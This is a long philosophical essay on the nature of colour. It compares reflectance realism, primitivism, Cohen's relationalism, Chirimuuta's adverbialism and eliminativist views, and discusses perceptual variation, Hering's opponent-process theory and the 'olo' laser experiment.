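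The examples of the soup and the pigeon do not show that primitive colours can have effects alongside reflectance. A soup's temperature has effects because it is closely tied to the average energy of the moving molecules, and physicists explain it in those terms. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, most of us would say that the thing's being red and its being scarlet do not compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red. It would take further argument to show that primitive redness is related to reflectance in the same way.

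Campbell's comparison also works only against a particular reflectance curve. The tomato would have looked red with a somewhat different curve, so its exact curve is too specific to be the best explanation of why it looks red. But Byrne and Hilbert identify red with a type of reflectance that includes every curve with the right effect on the cones. The tomato would still have had this type of reflectance if a different pigment had made it red, but not if it had been green. So by Campbell's test, the type makes whatever difference to experience redness makes.

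If the stronger version of the link between colours and reflectances is true, nothing could have one without the other, so no experiment can separate them. A primitivist has to rely on how colours seem, and on resemblances that are obvious among colours but hard to find among reflectance curves. A reflectance realist can reply that a separate colour property is unnecessary because it adds nothing to the explanation of any experience. This dispute matters less for whether colour perception tracks objective reality than for the nature of colour, because an experience that varies with one of two inseparable properties also varies with the other.

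## The view that colours are relations between objects and perceivers

Two people with normal vision look at the same green chip in the same light. One says it is pure green, and the other says it has a little blue in it. If the chip has its colour independently of anyone who looks at it, as reflectance realists and primitivists believe, at most one of them can be right. Relationalists think a thing's colour involves a relation to a perceiver, much as being a sister involves a relation to a sibling. A woman can be Anna's sister without being Ben's, and the chip can be pure green to one person and bluish green to another.

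### Locke's powers

The idea descends from John Locke, who in 1690 divided the qualities of bodies into two groups. However often someone divides a grain of wheat, each piece still has a size, a shape and a state of motion or rest. Locke called these primary qualities and thought that our ideas of them resemble them. He called colours, sounds and tastes secondary qualities, and wrote that in the objects they are nothing but "powers to produce various sensations in us", which depend on the size, shape and motion of parts too small to see. A snowball has the power to make us see white, but nothing in the snowball resembles the white we see.

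Locke supported this with the example of manna, a sweet, pale plant resin. Manna can cause sickness and stomach pains, and everyone agrees that the pains are not in the manna. Its particles also act on our bodies to make us taste sweetness and see whiteness. Locke saw no reason to say that the whiteness is in the manna but the pain is not.

Locke was less clear about whether a colour is an object's power to produce an appearance or only the appearance. He denied that porphyry, a red and white stone, has any colour in the dark, although it keeps the texture that makes it look red in the light. But if colour is the power, porphyry should keep its colour in the dark, because it keeps the power. Byrne and Hilbert note in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?* that Locke was arguably an eliminativist, who did not think that bodies have colours at all.

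His modern successors chose the power. Their view is called dispositionalism, and its usual formula is:

*x* is blue if and only if *x* is disposed to look blue to normal perceivers in normal conditions.

On this view a blue cup stays blue in a closed cupboard, just as a glass stays fragile when nobody drops it. The noon sky also counts as blue, because it is disposed to look blue to people who look up. The view does not require the sky to stay blue under the two-sided lighting that was a problem for productance.

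Mark Johnston defended a version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnston concluded that no property satisfies all our core beliefs about a colour, but that dispositions to look coloured come closest. They fail to satisfy only Revelation, and Johnston thought giving up that belief was a small loss. Johnston also answered the objection that dispositions cause nothing, since a glass breaks because of its structure and not because of its fragility. On Johnston's account, an object has a "constituted disposition" when it has some intrinsic property that would produce the effect in the right circumstances, so having the disposition already involves having the property that causes the experience.

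### Whether the formula is circular

The word "blue" appears on both sides of the formula. Christopher Peacocke pointed out that we understand "looks blue" by understanding "looks" and "blue", so nobody who lacked the concept of blue could acquire it from the formula. Byrne and Hilbert agree, but they think this defeats the formula only as a definition. As a claim about which property blue is, it can be circular and still have content. The claim that being square is being disposed to look square is circular in the same way, but it can't be trivial, because most philosophers think it is false.

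Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, raise a more serious objection about what we see. Suppose that to see a fire engine as red is to see it as disposed to look red. On this account, to look red is to look disposed to look red, so the viewer must see the fire engine as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end. Replacing "red" with "blue" gives a regress with the same structure, and no step in either regress explains how red differs from blue. Boghossian and Velleman conclude that if dispositionalists were right, nobody could see a thing as having one colour and not another.

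Boghossian and Velleman compare the formula with two answers to "Who is Sam?" The answer "the father of Sam's children" doesn't help much, but it could be true. The answer "the father of Sam's father" can't be true, because nobody can be his own grandfather. Defining courage as a disposition to act courageously is like the first answer, but they think the account of seeing red is like the second.

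In reply, Byrne and Hilbert imagine a man called Griffin looking at a fire truck. If red is the disposition to look red, then all the increasingly long phrases in the chain refer to the same property. Griffin therefore has to see only that property, not an endless series of things. He can see it without thinking of it under any of those descriptions, just as a child can see Venus without knowing that it is both the morning star and the evening star.

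The reply works for a dispositionalist who only wants to say which property red is. It does not help someone who hoped the formula would explain what makes an experience an experience of red, because Griffin's ability to see red was taken for granted.

Peacocke avoids the circle by taking the colour word out of the right-hand side of the definition. When we see a ripe tomato, part of our visual field has a quality that Peacocke calls red′. For the tomato to be red is for it to be disposed to appear in red′ parts of the visual field. Boghossian and Velleman argue that this account fits pain much better than colour. When a pin pricks a finger, we feel the pain in the finger and think of the pin as its cause, but we see the pin's silver colour on the pin. If Peacocke were right, we would experience one quality in the visual field and attribute a different one to the object. This difference between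 pain and colour also weakens Locke's comparison between whiteness and stomach pain.

### Whether colours look like dispositions

Dispositionalists also face the objection that colours do not look the way their theory implies. Boghossian and Velleman observe that when someone switches on a lamp in a dark room, the colours of the furniture look as if the light has revealed them. If colours looked like dispositions, they would seem to come on with the lamp. After-images are even harder for the theory to explain. The red spot we see after a camera flash has the same colour as a fire hydrant, but we see the spot as existing only while we see it, so it can hardly look disposed to look red to other people at other times.

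Colin McGinn defended dispositionalism in 1983 but had given it up by 1996, partly because of how colours look. He wrote that we see a thing's redness as "wholly on the object", much as we see its shape, and that "no relation to perceivers enters into how the color appears". Cohen's *Color Relationalism* lists Johnston and about a dozen other philosophers who have said something similar.

Jonathan Cohen, the leading defender of relationalism, replies that his critics already accept that the colours on the back of a compact disc look relational, because they shift whenever the viewer moves. But the colours of ordinary matt objects also shift with the light, the background and the angle of view. If the disc's shifting colours are evidence of a relation, a matt mug's should be too, even though they change more slowly and we notice it less.

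Besides, not seeing a relation is different from seeing that there is none. A car's motion is relative to the road, and its speed would be different relative to another car, but the car simply looks as if it is moving. McGinn made the stronger claim that colours positively look intrinsic to objects. Even if that is true, it counts against dispositionalism only to the extent that we can learn what sort of property a colour is by looking at it. That assumption is a milder form of Revelation and is open to the same doubt.

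### Who counts as normal

The formula also refers to normal perceivers and normal conditions, and nobody has found a principled way to say what these are. C. L. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) made this objection famous. The sky looks blue at noon and orange near the horizon at dusk, so its colour depends on which hour counts as normal. We could choose noon, but only by convention, and choosing normal perceivers is even harder.

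The standard test case is unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. In their 2003 defence of reflectance realism, Byrne and Hilbert cite a 1968 experiment in which Leo Hurvich and his colleagues had 50 people find it among monochromatic lights. The wavelengths they picked ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. This is a wide range, because a light 15 nanometres from a person's own unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. A 505-nanometre light therefore looks yellowish green to someone who picked 490 and bluish green to someone who picked 520, though both pass the standard tests for colour blindness.

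Cohen attributes such differences to many small variations between eyes, including the cones' sensitivity curves, the proportions of cone types, and the amount of pigment in the lens and in the macula, the central part of the retina. None of these has a correct value. A majority of people might agree on a narrower range, but if different people had survived an epidemic, the majority would have been different, and it is odd to suppose that grass would have changed colour as a result.

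Other eyes differ much more. People without M cones can match a yellow light with a red light alone. By Smith and Pokorny's figures, a red light of 640 nanometres must be about 3.75 times as intense as a yellow light of 580 nanometres to match it for them. At those intensities the two lights look different to most people, because their M cones respond only about a sixth as strongly to the red as to the yellow.

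Dogs, like most mammals, have two cone types, with peak sensitivities near 429 and 555 nanometres. In a 1989 study by Jay Neitz and colleagues, dogs could not tell light of about 480 nanometres, which people see as blue, from white light. Chickens have four cone types, with peaks near 415, 455, 508 and 571 nanometres. Two lights match for an animal if each of its cone types responds equally to both, which means two cone types for a dog, three for most people and four for a chicken.

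Cohen's *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited* uses the example of the pigeon, which needs four primary lights to match an arbitrary colour where a person needs three. Some pairs of surfaces therefore match for people but not for pigeons, so at least one surface in each pair must look different to the two species. We can establish this difference even though we don't know what either surface looks like to a pigeon.

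Variation also occurs within a single person. A chip that looks unique green against one background can look yellowish or bluish against another.

### Cohen's argument for relationalism

Hardin took facts like these to show that nothing outside the mind is coloured, but Cohen draws a different conclusion. A review of Cohen's 2009 book *The Red and the Real* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concentrates on an example from the book. A chip looks unique green to John and greenish blue to Jane because of inborn differences between their visual systems. Each experience represents the chip as having a certain colour, and either neither experience is accurate, only one is, or both are.

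Cohen rejects the first possibility, that John and Jane are both wrong, as too sceptical. Variation remains however good the viewing conditions are, so if it shows that they are both wrong, practically nobody ever sees a colour correctly.

The next possibility is that one of them is right and the other wrong, but choosing John over Jane would be arbitrary. Any fact about the chip, the light or the eye that supports John has a matching fact that supports Jane. Both have cones that respond to the chip in a regular way, and both have ancestors who survived by using eyes like theirs.

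That leaves the possibility that both are right. They could not both be right if being unique green were like being square. They can be if the chip is unique green for John in John's circumstances and greenish blue for Jane in Jane's. Cohen compares this with teaching. That Aristotle was Alexander's teacher neither requires nor rules out that he was Cleopatra's. Cohen replaces the dispositionalist's formula with one that has no normal perceivers in it:

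*x* is blue for perceiver *S* in circumstance *C* if and only if *x* is disposed to look blue to *S* in *C*.

Strictly speaking, an object is blue only for a particular perceiver in particular circumstances, and at the same time it has many other colours for other perceivers and in other circumstances.

Cohen infers from the variation that both people are right, and then that colours are relations, because he takes these to be the best explanations. He does not present this as a proof, and a better explanation could undermine either step.

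### Whether one perceiver could be right without our knowing it

Byrne, Hilbert and the philosopher Michael Tye think a better explanation is that there is a fact about whether the chip is unique green, so at most one of the pair is right, but we may never find out which. The reasoning, as set out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that they can't both be right, because they contradict each other, and at least one must be right, or else we are all wrong about colours. So exactly one is right, even if no evidence could ever identify which. Our ignorance is not mysterious, because whether a chip is exactly unique green affects only how it looks to people, whereas we could check the shape of a box by touch or with a ruler.

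Cohen replies that several hundred years of systematic effort have failed to find a fact that would settle such cases. This failure would be good evidence that there is no such fact if we could expect the fact to have detectable effects. But if the exact shade of a chip affects nothing but perceivers, we should expect the search to fail whether or not the fact exists.

His other replies are stronger. Byrne and Tye have suggested that we know too little about how colour vision works and why it evolved. Cohen answers that if we knew everything about it, we would have a complete causal story for John and another for Jane, but still no reason to prefer either. Natural selection might be a reason to treat daylight, rather than moonlight, as the condition under which our eyes are accurate. But our ancestors saw things in many kinds of daylight, against many backgrounds and from many distances,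 and people with eyes like John's and people with eyes like Jane's both left descendants.

Cohen also considers an imaginary extra sense for colour, "shmision", that could be used to check vision. Shmision might also vary from person to person. If it did not, we would still need a reason to trust it over our eyes, and if it agreed with John, that would only add one more result on his side.

The reviewer finds a difficulty that is more awkward for reflectance realists. Many of them think that a brain state represents whatever it tracks in good conditions. The chip puts John's brain into one state and Jane's into another. Each state tracks a range of reflectances, and the chip's reflectance is in both ranges. By this standard both experiences are accurate, so the theory meant to explain how colours are represented leaves no way for John to be right and Jane wrong. Primitivists who do not claim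 to explain representation in physical terms avoid this argument, but they must then say that John sees the chip correctly and that nothing further explains why.

If both ranges of reflectance are real and the chip belongs to both, it seems that John and Jane could both be right without colours being relations. Mark Kalderon and Vivian Mizrahi have defended a view of this sort, on which a thing has many colours of its own and each perceiver's visual system picks out some of them. Reflectance realists used the same idea to explain how goldfish and people can both see colours correctly. Someone who saw the chip as orange would still be mistaken, because the chip is not in any range that a normal person's experience of orange tracks.

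To rule this out, Cohen imagines Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, whose cones are alike and whose visual systems track the same reflectances, but whose brains process the signals so differently that something that looks blue to one looks orange to the other. They can't be picking out different colours in the object, because they respond to the same reflectances. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants the case some force but points out that it is hypothetical. Cohen's argument began with measured differences between real people, and those differences fit Kalderon and Mizrahi's view as well as they fit relationalism.

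### Error and disagreement

Cohen allows for a few kinds of mistake about colour, even if things have whatever colours they appear to have to each person. A person who hallucinates a pink elephant is wrong because there is no elephant. A tomato that used telekinesis to stimulate someone's brain directly would cause an experience of red by the wrong route, and we could dismiss that experience without first deciding what colour the tomato is.

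The third kind is common. Some car parks have low-pressure sodium lamps, which emit almost only yellow light, and a coloured object may look grey under them. Cohen thinks the object really is grey for the person seeing it under that lamp. But someone who does not notice the lamp will wrongly conclude that it is grey in the ordinary sense.

Cohen's theory relies heavily on the "ordinary sense". When we call a lemon yellow, we mean something like yellow for the kinds of perceivers and conditions that matter in the present conversation, not yellow for one person at one moment. Cohen calls such colours coarse-grained, and they too are relations. They also allow people to disagree about colour. If John and Jane are choosing paint for a hall that hundreds of people will use, John can assert that the paint is unique green to most visitors, Jane can deny it, and one of them will be wrong. Their visual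 systems, however, do not contradict each other.

Critics object that this wrongly places the error in judgement rather than in vision. A driver who understands sodium lamps makes no false judgement about a car's colour, but the car still seems to look a colour that it is not. Cohen replies that we should not decide in advance whether an error belongs to vision or to thought. He may be right, and a relationalist can say that each of Todorović's identical rings is the grey it appears to be, for that viewer on that background. But calling the experience accurate does not make it better evidence about the rings.

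Byrne and Hilbert also object that colours specific to one person in one circumstance hardly ever recur, so they cannot reliably indicate that a fruit is ripe. Cohen concedes this and relies on coarse-grained colours instead, since ripe fruits that differ slightly from moment to moment may all be crimson by a looser standard. The concession is sensible, but it means that the useful part of colour vision depends on what stays the same across circumstances, which reflectance realists have long emphasised.

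A last problem is that something at the edge of the visual field, where colour vision is poor, can look reddish without looking any particular shade of red. By Cohen's formula it would then be reddish for the viewer but no particular shade, which sounds like having a weight but no particular weight. Cohen offers two replies. We can decline to count peripheral vision as accurate, for which there are good independent reasons, such as its poor ability to tell things apart. Or we can accept the odd result, since a relation to a visual system in an odd state may itself be odd.

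### Colour as a way of seeing

Relationalists still attribute colours to objects, but Mazviita Chirimuuta's *Outside Color* (2015) does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chirimuuta's view, colour adverbialism, is that colours are properties of perceptual processes involving objects, brains and minds. On this view, someone who sees the colours of a garden is "seeing in a colourful way", much as someone can walk quickly without there being a separate object called quickness.

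Chirimuuta developed this account with the vision scientist Frederick Kingdom, drawing on research into what colour vision is for. They present it as a better explanation of that research than the theory that objects are coloured or the theory that nothing is. The case of John and Jane is easy to explain on this account. They see the same chip in slightly different ways, just as two people may walk down the same street at slightly different speeds, and the question of which person is correct doesn't arise in either case.

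The difficulty is that seeing seems to be correct or incorrect. Boghossian and Velleman had already objected to an extreme adverbialism about colour, on which experience does not attribute colours to things. They argued that seeing something as red can be an illusion, so it must have content that could be false. An adverbialist can answer that a process may go well or badly without being true or false. A dog that fails to tell ripe fruit from unripe by colour has done badly at finding food, even if its experience is neither true nor false. But this answer seems incomplete. When a person sees two patches of the same paint as different because their backgrounds differ, the natural description is that the patches look different but are not.

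### Relative to perceivers and still objective

A property can be relative to perceivers and still be objective, though people often assume otherwise. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people. Being poisonous is therefore relative to a species, yet vets discover what is poisonous and can be wrong about it, and whether chocolate poisons a dog does not depend on what the dog thinks of it. Similarly, the power of Locke's manna to cause stomach pains was a fact about the manna and human stomachs before anyone had tasted it. An experimenter can also measure a person's unique green, and a chip can be unique green for John even if he has never seen it.

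Roberts (2013), in *Parsing the rainbow*, doubts that dispositions are relations. A vase is fragile by itself, even if we describe its fragility by mentioning blows it will never receive. If Roberts is right, a dispositionalist can hold that the chip's colour belongs to the chip alone, and that we mention perceivers only to specify what the colour disposes the chip to do.

Relational colours do depend on us in another sense. Edward Averill imagined a change in human eyes that would make some yellow things look red without physically changing them. If being yellow is looking yellow to whoever is normal at the time, those things would stop being yellow, whereas no change in our eyes could make a square thing round. A dispositionalist can avoid this result by tying the word "yellow" to human eyes as they are now, though that choice is again a convention.

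None of this makes colour experience unreliable. If Jane sees every green chip as slightly bluer than John does, she can still sort the chips, notice when one has faded and pick out the odd one in a box. A person's own eyes change little from hour to hour, so differences between people do little to weaken each person's evidence. But lighting and backgrounds change all the time, and a person who can't allow for them won't know whether a change in apparent colour comes from the chip or its surroundings.

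## The view that colours exist only in experience

Relationalists think objects are coloured, but only in relation to other things. Eliminativists think a colour would have to be a property an object has all by itself, and that nothing is coloured. They agree with primitivists that a ripe tomato looks as if a simple redness covered its skin, but they think nothing has such a property.

Galileo argued for this view in *The Assayer* (1623) with the example of a tickle. A feather moves and touches in the same way whether it is drawn under a person's nose or across a statue, but only the person feels a tickle, and nobody thinks the tickle is in the feather. Galileo thought that tastes, smells and colours were like the tickle. He wrote that without living creatures, "all these qualities would be wiped away and annihilated".

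Hardly anyone now disputes what eliminativists, following Galileo, say about the objects themselves. Boghossian and Velleman point out in *Physicalist Theories of Color* (1991) that realists and eliminativists can agree on every fact about a tomato's molecules, the light it reflects and the experiences it causes. They disagree about whether any of those facts amounts to the tomato having the property it appears to have. The eliminativist therefore has to say what that property is and show that physicists will not find it in the tomato.

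### Colours borrowed from the visual field

Boghossian and Velleman's own view is projectivism. According to Egan, its central idea is that some features we attribute to things are not there for us to discover, because we or our perceptual systems project them onto the world.

Boghossian and Velleman return to an example they used against dispositionalism, the red spot that a camera flash leaves behind. The spot appears in front of the photographer's face, but it doesn't look as if anything is hovering there. They compare it to a coffee stain on a picture, which covers part of the picture without depicting anything. To describe the spot, they say, we have to mention the visual field's own qualities as well as the scene it represents. Double vision is similar. Pressing the side of one eye makes a line of print split in two, but no effort will make the page look as if the line had been printed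 twice.

Boghossian and Velleman then move from these unusual cases to ordinary ones. They rely on their point against Peacocke that when we look at a thing, we see only one colour, and we see it on the thing. They conclude that vision takes a quality of the visual field and attributes it to the object, which is what Hume meant by the mind's "gilding or staining" things.

It may seem incredible that vision would make such a crude mistake as to present colours as being in objects. Defenders of this view reply with Wittgenstein's imagined case of plants whose leaves have patches that hurt anyone who touches them. We would speak of pain-patches as we now speak of red patches, and might well come to feel the pain as being in the leaf. Perhaps the only reason we don't already feel pain as being in objects is that so many different kinds of thing cause it.

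One good reply for realists is that the spot is an illusion. According to Byrne and Hilbert, the experience represents a red patch at a certain place, but there is no red patch there or in the mind. Boghossian and Velleman would say that this misdescribes the spot, because it does not even look as if it is really there. Both sides are describing the same experience, and it is hard to see what could settle which description is better.

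The other reply is more damaging. If science has shown that tomatoes aren't red, Byrne asks, hasn't it also shown that experiences have no sensuous qualities? Neuroscientists have not found any. Boghossian and Velleman allow that the visual field may turn out to be a structure of neurons, but science finds no more redness in neurons than in tomatoes. A projectivist could insist that we know the redness is in the experience because we are having the experience, but people claim to know in much the same way that the tomato is red. This is a problem for projectivism in particular, because an eliminativist can hold that nothing has this redness, inside the head or outside.

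### Perfect colours

Chalmers develops a view of this kind in *Perception and the Fall from Eden*. He imagines a Garden of Eden where an apple was "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red". Viewers were in direct contact with its perfect redness, without any chain of causes running through light and nerves. Then people found out about illusions, and later about retinas and reflected light, and lost their reasons for believing in perfect colours. But Chalmers thinks experience still presents objects as having them.

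Illusions are a weak reason to doubt that anything is perfectly red, since some experiences could be illusory and others not. A better reason, much like Mackie's objection to primitivism, is that science explains how we see without appealing to perfect redness. Chalmers relies most on a third argument. He imagines two communities whose members differ slightly in their wiring, so that the same apple normally causes the experience we have of red things in one community and the experience we have of green things in the other. If both communities see the apple correctly, it is both perfectly red and perfectly green. Since we could add a community for every other colour, everything would have every perfect colour and nobody could ever be wrong about one. If only one community is right, the other is wrong about apples all the time, although its eyes and brains work just as well. Evolution would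 not favour either, so we would have no reason to think that we were the ones who saw correctly. Chalmers concludes that neither community is right and that nothing is perfectly coloured.

The argument is good against primitivists. Reflectance realists will say that it is not about colour as we see it, because experience attributes a type of reflectance to the apple. Chalmers thinks this gets experience wrong, since the redness does not seem to be a microphysical property or a disposition. But a thing's appearance need not reveal its nature, as the example of water shows. To rule out reflectance, an eliminativist needs to identify a feature that colours plainly have and reflectances lack.

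### The argument from structure

Hardin, whose *Color for Philosophers* made the problem of normal perceivers famous, draws on the division between binary hues, such as purple, and unique hues, such as green. Any purple must have some red in it, whereas a green can be free of both blue and yellow. Hardin takes these to be facts about what purple and green are.

There can be a pure yellow but not a pure orange, because every orange is partly red and partly yellow. If colours are physical properties, some physical difference between yellow and orange must explain this. No such difference is known. Light of 580 nanometres looks yellow and light of 600 looks orange, but each consists of a single wavelength, so they are equally pure physically. Similarly, purple looks partly red, but the reflectance curve of a purple cloth doesn't contain the curve of a red one. Hardin infers that the colours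 we experience are not properties of lights or surfaces.

Byrne and Hilbert accept what Hardin says about purple and green, and try to find the structure in surfaces. They start from the fact that people can estimate how much of each hue a colour contains, such as 40 per cent red and 60 per cent yellow, and that different people give similar answers. They take this to show how experience represents objects. On their view, an object looks to have certain amounts of four "hue magnitudes", R, Y, G and B, and experience represents these amounts as shares of a total:

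$$\text{share of red} = \frac{R}{R+Y+G+B}$$

They compare this to describing a rectangle by saying that its height is 25 per cent of its height and width added together. Their illustrative figures are these, with unique green added:

| What the object looks like | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Purple | 55% | 0 | 0 | 45% |
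| Unique green | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Purple is more like blue than like green because purple things and blue things both seem to have a good deal of blue in them. Orange can't be pure because anything that looks orange seems to have both red and yellow in it.

If this is right, Hardin's question becomes whether the four magnitudes are physical. Byrne and Hilbert sketch a rule on which an object has some red in it if the light it reflects would excite L cones more than M cones. On Smith and Pokorny's figures, this rule gives the wrong result for a surface that reflects only light of 540 nanometres, which looks green. One unit of that light excites L cones by 0.566 and M cones by 0.393, so the rule counts the surface as reddish. On the same scale, white light excites L cones about twice as much as M cones, so we could double the M figures to make white neutral. The surface then scores 0.787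 for M against 0.566 for L and correctly counts as green, but we chose the new scale because of what looks white to people.

Byrne and Hilbert say that the rule was only an illustration, and that the magnitudes themselves do not depend on cones. But any better rule will still need a scale, and the problem is worse for shares. We can add a rectangle's height to its width because both are lengths. To add R to Y, we need a way to convert one into the other, and nothing in a surface determines that conversion.

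In a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's article, the philosopher Adam Pautz objected that equal steps in how yellowish things look do not correspond to equal steps in the cone differences, and that it makes no sense to call one set of reflectances twice another. Byrne and Hilbert answered that this confuses properties with our ways of representing them. For example, the number four is twice two, but a temperature of 4°F is not twice a temperature of 2°F. Their point is correct, but it helps Hardin. Measured from absolute zero, the two temperatures differ by less than half of one per cent, so the "twice" comes from where the Fahrenheit scale puts its zero. If the 60 per cent of red in an orange comes from our scale in the same way, so does part of the structure that Byrne and Hilbert wanted to find in the orange.

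Hardin's own commentary made a related complaint, that we can say how accurately people judge lengths because we have rulers, but we have no independent way to measure the red in an orange. Byrne and Hilbert accept that there may be facts about hue that nobody can know, and Hardin compared these to the ether, the undetectable medium that physicists once thought carried light. Byrne and Hilbert replied that experimenters had looked for an effect of the ether and failed to find it, whereas no experiment has shown that nothing is unique green, a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Cohen objected that nothing else we know gives us reason to think that some chip is unique green. They answered with a row of green chips that runs in tiny steps from slightly bluish to slightly yellowish. The smaller the steps, the more likely it is that some chip in the row is unique green, even if nobody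 can say which.

Byrne and Hilbert have shown that surfaces can meet physical conditions with the right structure for colours, which Hardin had said was impossible. But nobody would have thought to group surfaces by those conditions without first asking people what they see.

### Whether the brain has four basic hues

Three other commentators, Scott Huettel, Thomas Polger and Michael Riley, asked why there should be exactly four hue magnitudes. The usual answer is Hering's theory, with its red–green and blue–yellow channels. Byrne and Hilbert say that their proposal does not require the theory, though they use it to explain how the visual system could work out the shares. Hardin needs something like it too, since his claim that the structure of the hues matches nothing known "lying outside of nervous systems" suggests that it does match something inside them.

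It now looks doubtful that unique hues are special. If they were, we would expect the visual system to represent them more precisely than other hues. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014) tested this in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections* and found that people's choices of unique hues varied as much as their choices of binary hues. *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture* (Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson, 2022) adds cross-cultural evidence.

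The next year the same three researchers rejected the theory outright. They deny that we can fully describe every colour by how reddish or greenish, bluish or yellowish, and blackish or whitish it looks, and that the brain has three innate mechanisms for these pairs. They think the retina compares cone signals to encode information about the spectrum efficiently, not as a first step towards producing red, green, blue and yellow.

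The question is not settled. The imaging work in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex* found neurons that combine the cone signals roughly as colour judgements would suggest, and failing to find a mechanism is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. People also understand the instruction to pick a green with no blue or yellow in it.

If Conway is right, Byrne and Hilbert can no longer point to the brain to explain why there are four magnitudes. Conway's view is a bigger problem for Hardin, because the argument from structure assumes that purple has to be a mixture and green does not. If people learn that division, perhaps along with their colour words, a theory of surfaces does not have to reproduce it. An eliminativist could argue from resemblance instead, since purple is closer to blue than to green whether or not any hue is unique. That argument is weaker,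 because surfaces with similar effects on the three cone types tend to look similar, so types of reflectance can already be roughly ordered by resemblance.

### A colour that no surface has

Ordinary light never excites M cones alone, because every wavelength that excites them also excites L cones or S cones. In 2025 James Carl Fong, Austin Roorda and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that they had nearly done this with a laser. They identified the L, M and S cones in a small patch of a person's retina, then tracked the eye's movements and aimed weak pulses of green light at the M cones, one cell at a time. According to *A New Color Comes into View* in Optics & Photonics News, the system can control up to 1,000 receptors at once.

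Five people took part, including three of the paper's authors. They saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. The team called it olo, after 010, which stands for L cones off, M cones on and S cones off.

The participants also tried to match olo with ordinary light. Even the nearest monochromatic light, a teal, was too pale, and they could get a match only by adding white light to the olo. Write $O$ for olo, $W$ for the white light and $T$ for the teal, with $w$ and $t$ for the amounts. By Grassmann's rules we can treat the match as an equation:

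$$O + w\,W = t\,T, \quad\text{so}\quad O = t\,T - w\,W$$

To produce olo, a lamp would have to give out a negative amount of white light, which is impossible. The paper's abstract, which appears in pixelsham's *Olo* (2025), describes only a "partial expansion" of colour space, because other cones responded slightly along with the M cones.

Olo poses a problem for the view that each exact shade is the set of reflectances that produce it. No surface in ordinary light could excite the cones in the way that produces olo, so its set is empty, and the experience represents something that could not exist. An eliminativist may well take this as support, but vision sometimes represents impossible things even where nobody doubts that the property is real. After someone stares at a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without getting any higher, and this does not persuade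 anyone that motion exists only in experience. It is also debatable whether olo is a new colour, since the participants called it blue-green and only its saturation was unfamiliar.

The olo experiment is a better test of Byrne and Hilbert's sketch. According to the sketch, a light that excites only M cones should look partly green, because it excites M cones more than L cones. It should look equally yellow, because it excites L and M cones together more than S cones by the same amount. Olo should therefore look yellowish green, but the participants saw blue-green. Stray light on the L cones does not explain the difference, because it would have made the predicted colour yellower. The experiment had only five participants, but the result fits other evidence that hues do not follow directly from simple comparisons of cone signals.

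### If nothing is blue

If eliminativists are right, "the noon sky is blue" and "the noon sky is green" are both false. Yet only a child who says the second needs correcting. The philosopher Erik Myin adds that if every colour experience is an illusion, there is no normal case to compare the illusions with.

Boghossian and Velleman reply with the example of the sunrise. The sun appears to climb the sky, and people who say that it rises are reporting what they see, though they usually know that what they say is false. Someone who believed it would still be right about the time of day, where the shadows will fall and where to plant beans. Talk of "horizon-fall" would be truer but less useful, because most people find a moving sun easier to picture. The example is also a reply to Myin, since nobody has ever had a normal experience of the sun standing still while the horizon dropped.

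Defenders of this view admit that colour differs from the illusion that the sun moves. The sun always seems to move in the same way, but a jacket can look navy in the street and black in a restaurant, and we say that it is really navy. If both looks are illusions, they need to explain why we prefer one. They answer that the look of a thing in daylight tells us the most. We can work out from the jacket's look in the street how it will look in dim light, but we can't work backwards from its look in the restaurant, because jackets of other colours also look black there. On this view, we therefore call things by their daylight colours, and a "correct" colour judgement is one that follows this convention.

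Fictionalists about colour give a similar answer. It is right to say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and wrong to say that he lived in Paris, although he never existed, because we judge both claims by the stories. Fictionalists say we can likewise judge remarks about colour by how the world looks in good light. This comparison makes colour seem more a matter of choice than it is. Conan Doyle could have made Holmes live in Paris, but how a tomato looks at noon depends on its skin, the light and our eyes. The sunrise is therefore a better comparison.

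Boghossian and Velleman also suggest that the word "red" may not keep a single meaning. People want to report what they see and to say what is true. If tomatoes appear to have a property that they lack, these aims conflict, and "red" may come to have two senses. One refers to the property that things appear to have, and the other refers to whatever red-looking things have in common, so tomatoes are red in the second sense.

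Chalmers draws a similar distinction within experience itself, between perfect and imperfect accuracy. An experience of red is perfectly accurate only if the thing is perfectly red, and nothing in our world is. It is imperfectly accurate if the thing has a property that "matches" perfect redness, which roughly means that the property normally causes experiences of red, as perfect redness did in Eden. In our world the matching property is probably a type of reflectance. So the experience is imperfectly accurate when a red wall looks red, but not when a white wall looks red under a red lamp. Chalmers thinks that we ordinarily use this lower standard, and that we speak truly when we call the first experience accurate.

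This view fits the sky better than the realist theories do. Chalmers suggests that we may see the sky's blue as being at some distance from us, without belonging to any object. The matching property need not belong to an object either, and could be whatever in that direction normally causes the experience. The drawback is that Chalmers then differs very little from Byrne and Hilbert on what is true of walls and tomatoes. They disagree about whether experience also has further content that is always false, and no experiment on walls or tomatoes would show which of them is right.

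Neither of these answers gives every object a correct colour. Boghossian and Velleman mention things that look green in daylight but brown under an incandescent bulb, although most green things look green under both. How such a thing looks in daylight does not tell us how it will look indoors, so there is less reason to call its daylight colour the real one. Asking what the thing's surface normally causes, as Chalmers does, does not help either, because both kinds of light are normal. Boghossian and Velleman once asked a scientist who worked on colour vision why people think that most opaque objects have a real colour, and the scientist was surprised that people think so.

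## Where the boundaries between colours come from

People who disagree about whether a cornflower is really blue can still agree that English speakers call cornflowers, the noon sky and navy jackets "blue", but not grass. Nothing in the light marks where "green" gives way to "blue", but there could still be good reasons for the boundary to be where it is. The common conclusion that the boundary is arbitrary, meaning that it could just as well have been somewhere else, therefore needs separate evidence. If colour boundaries were arbitrary in this sense, peoples who had never met would put them in unrelated places.

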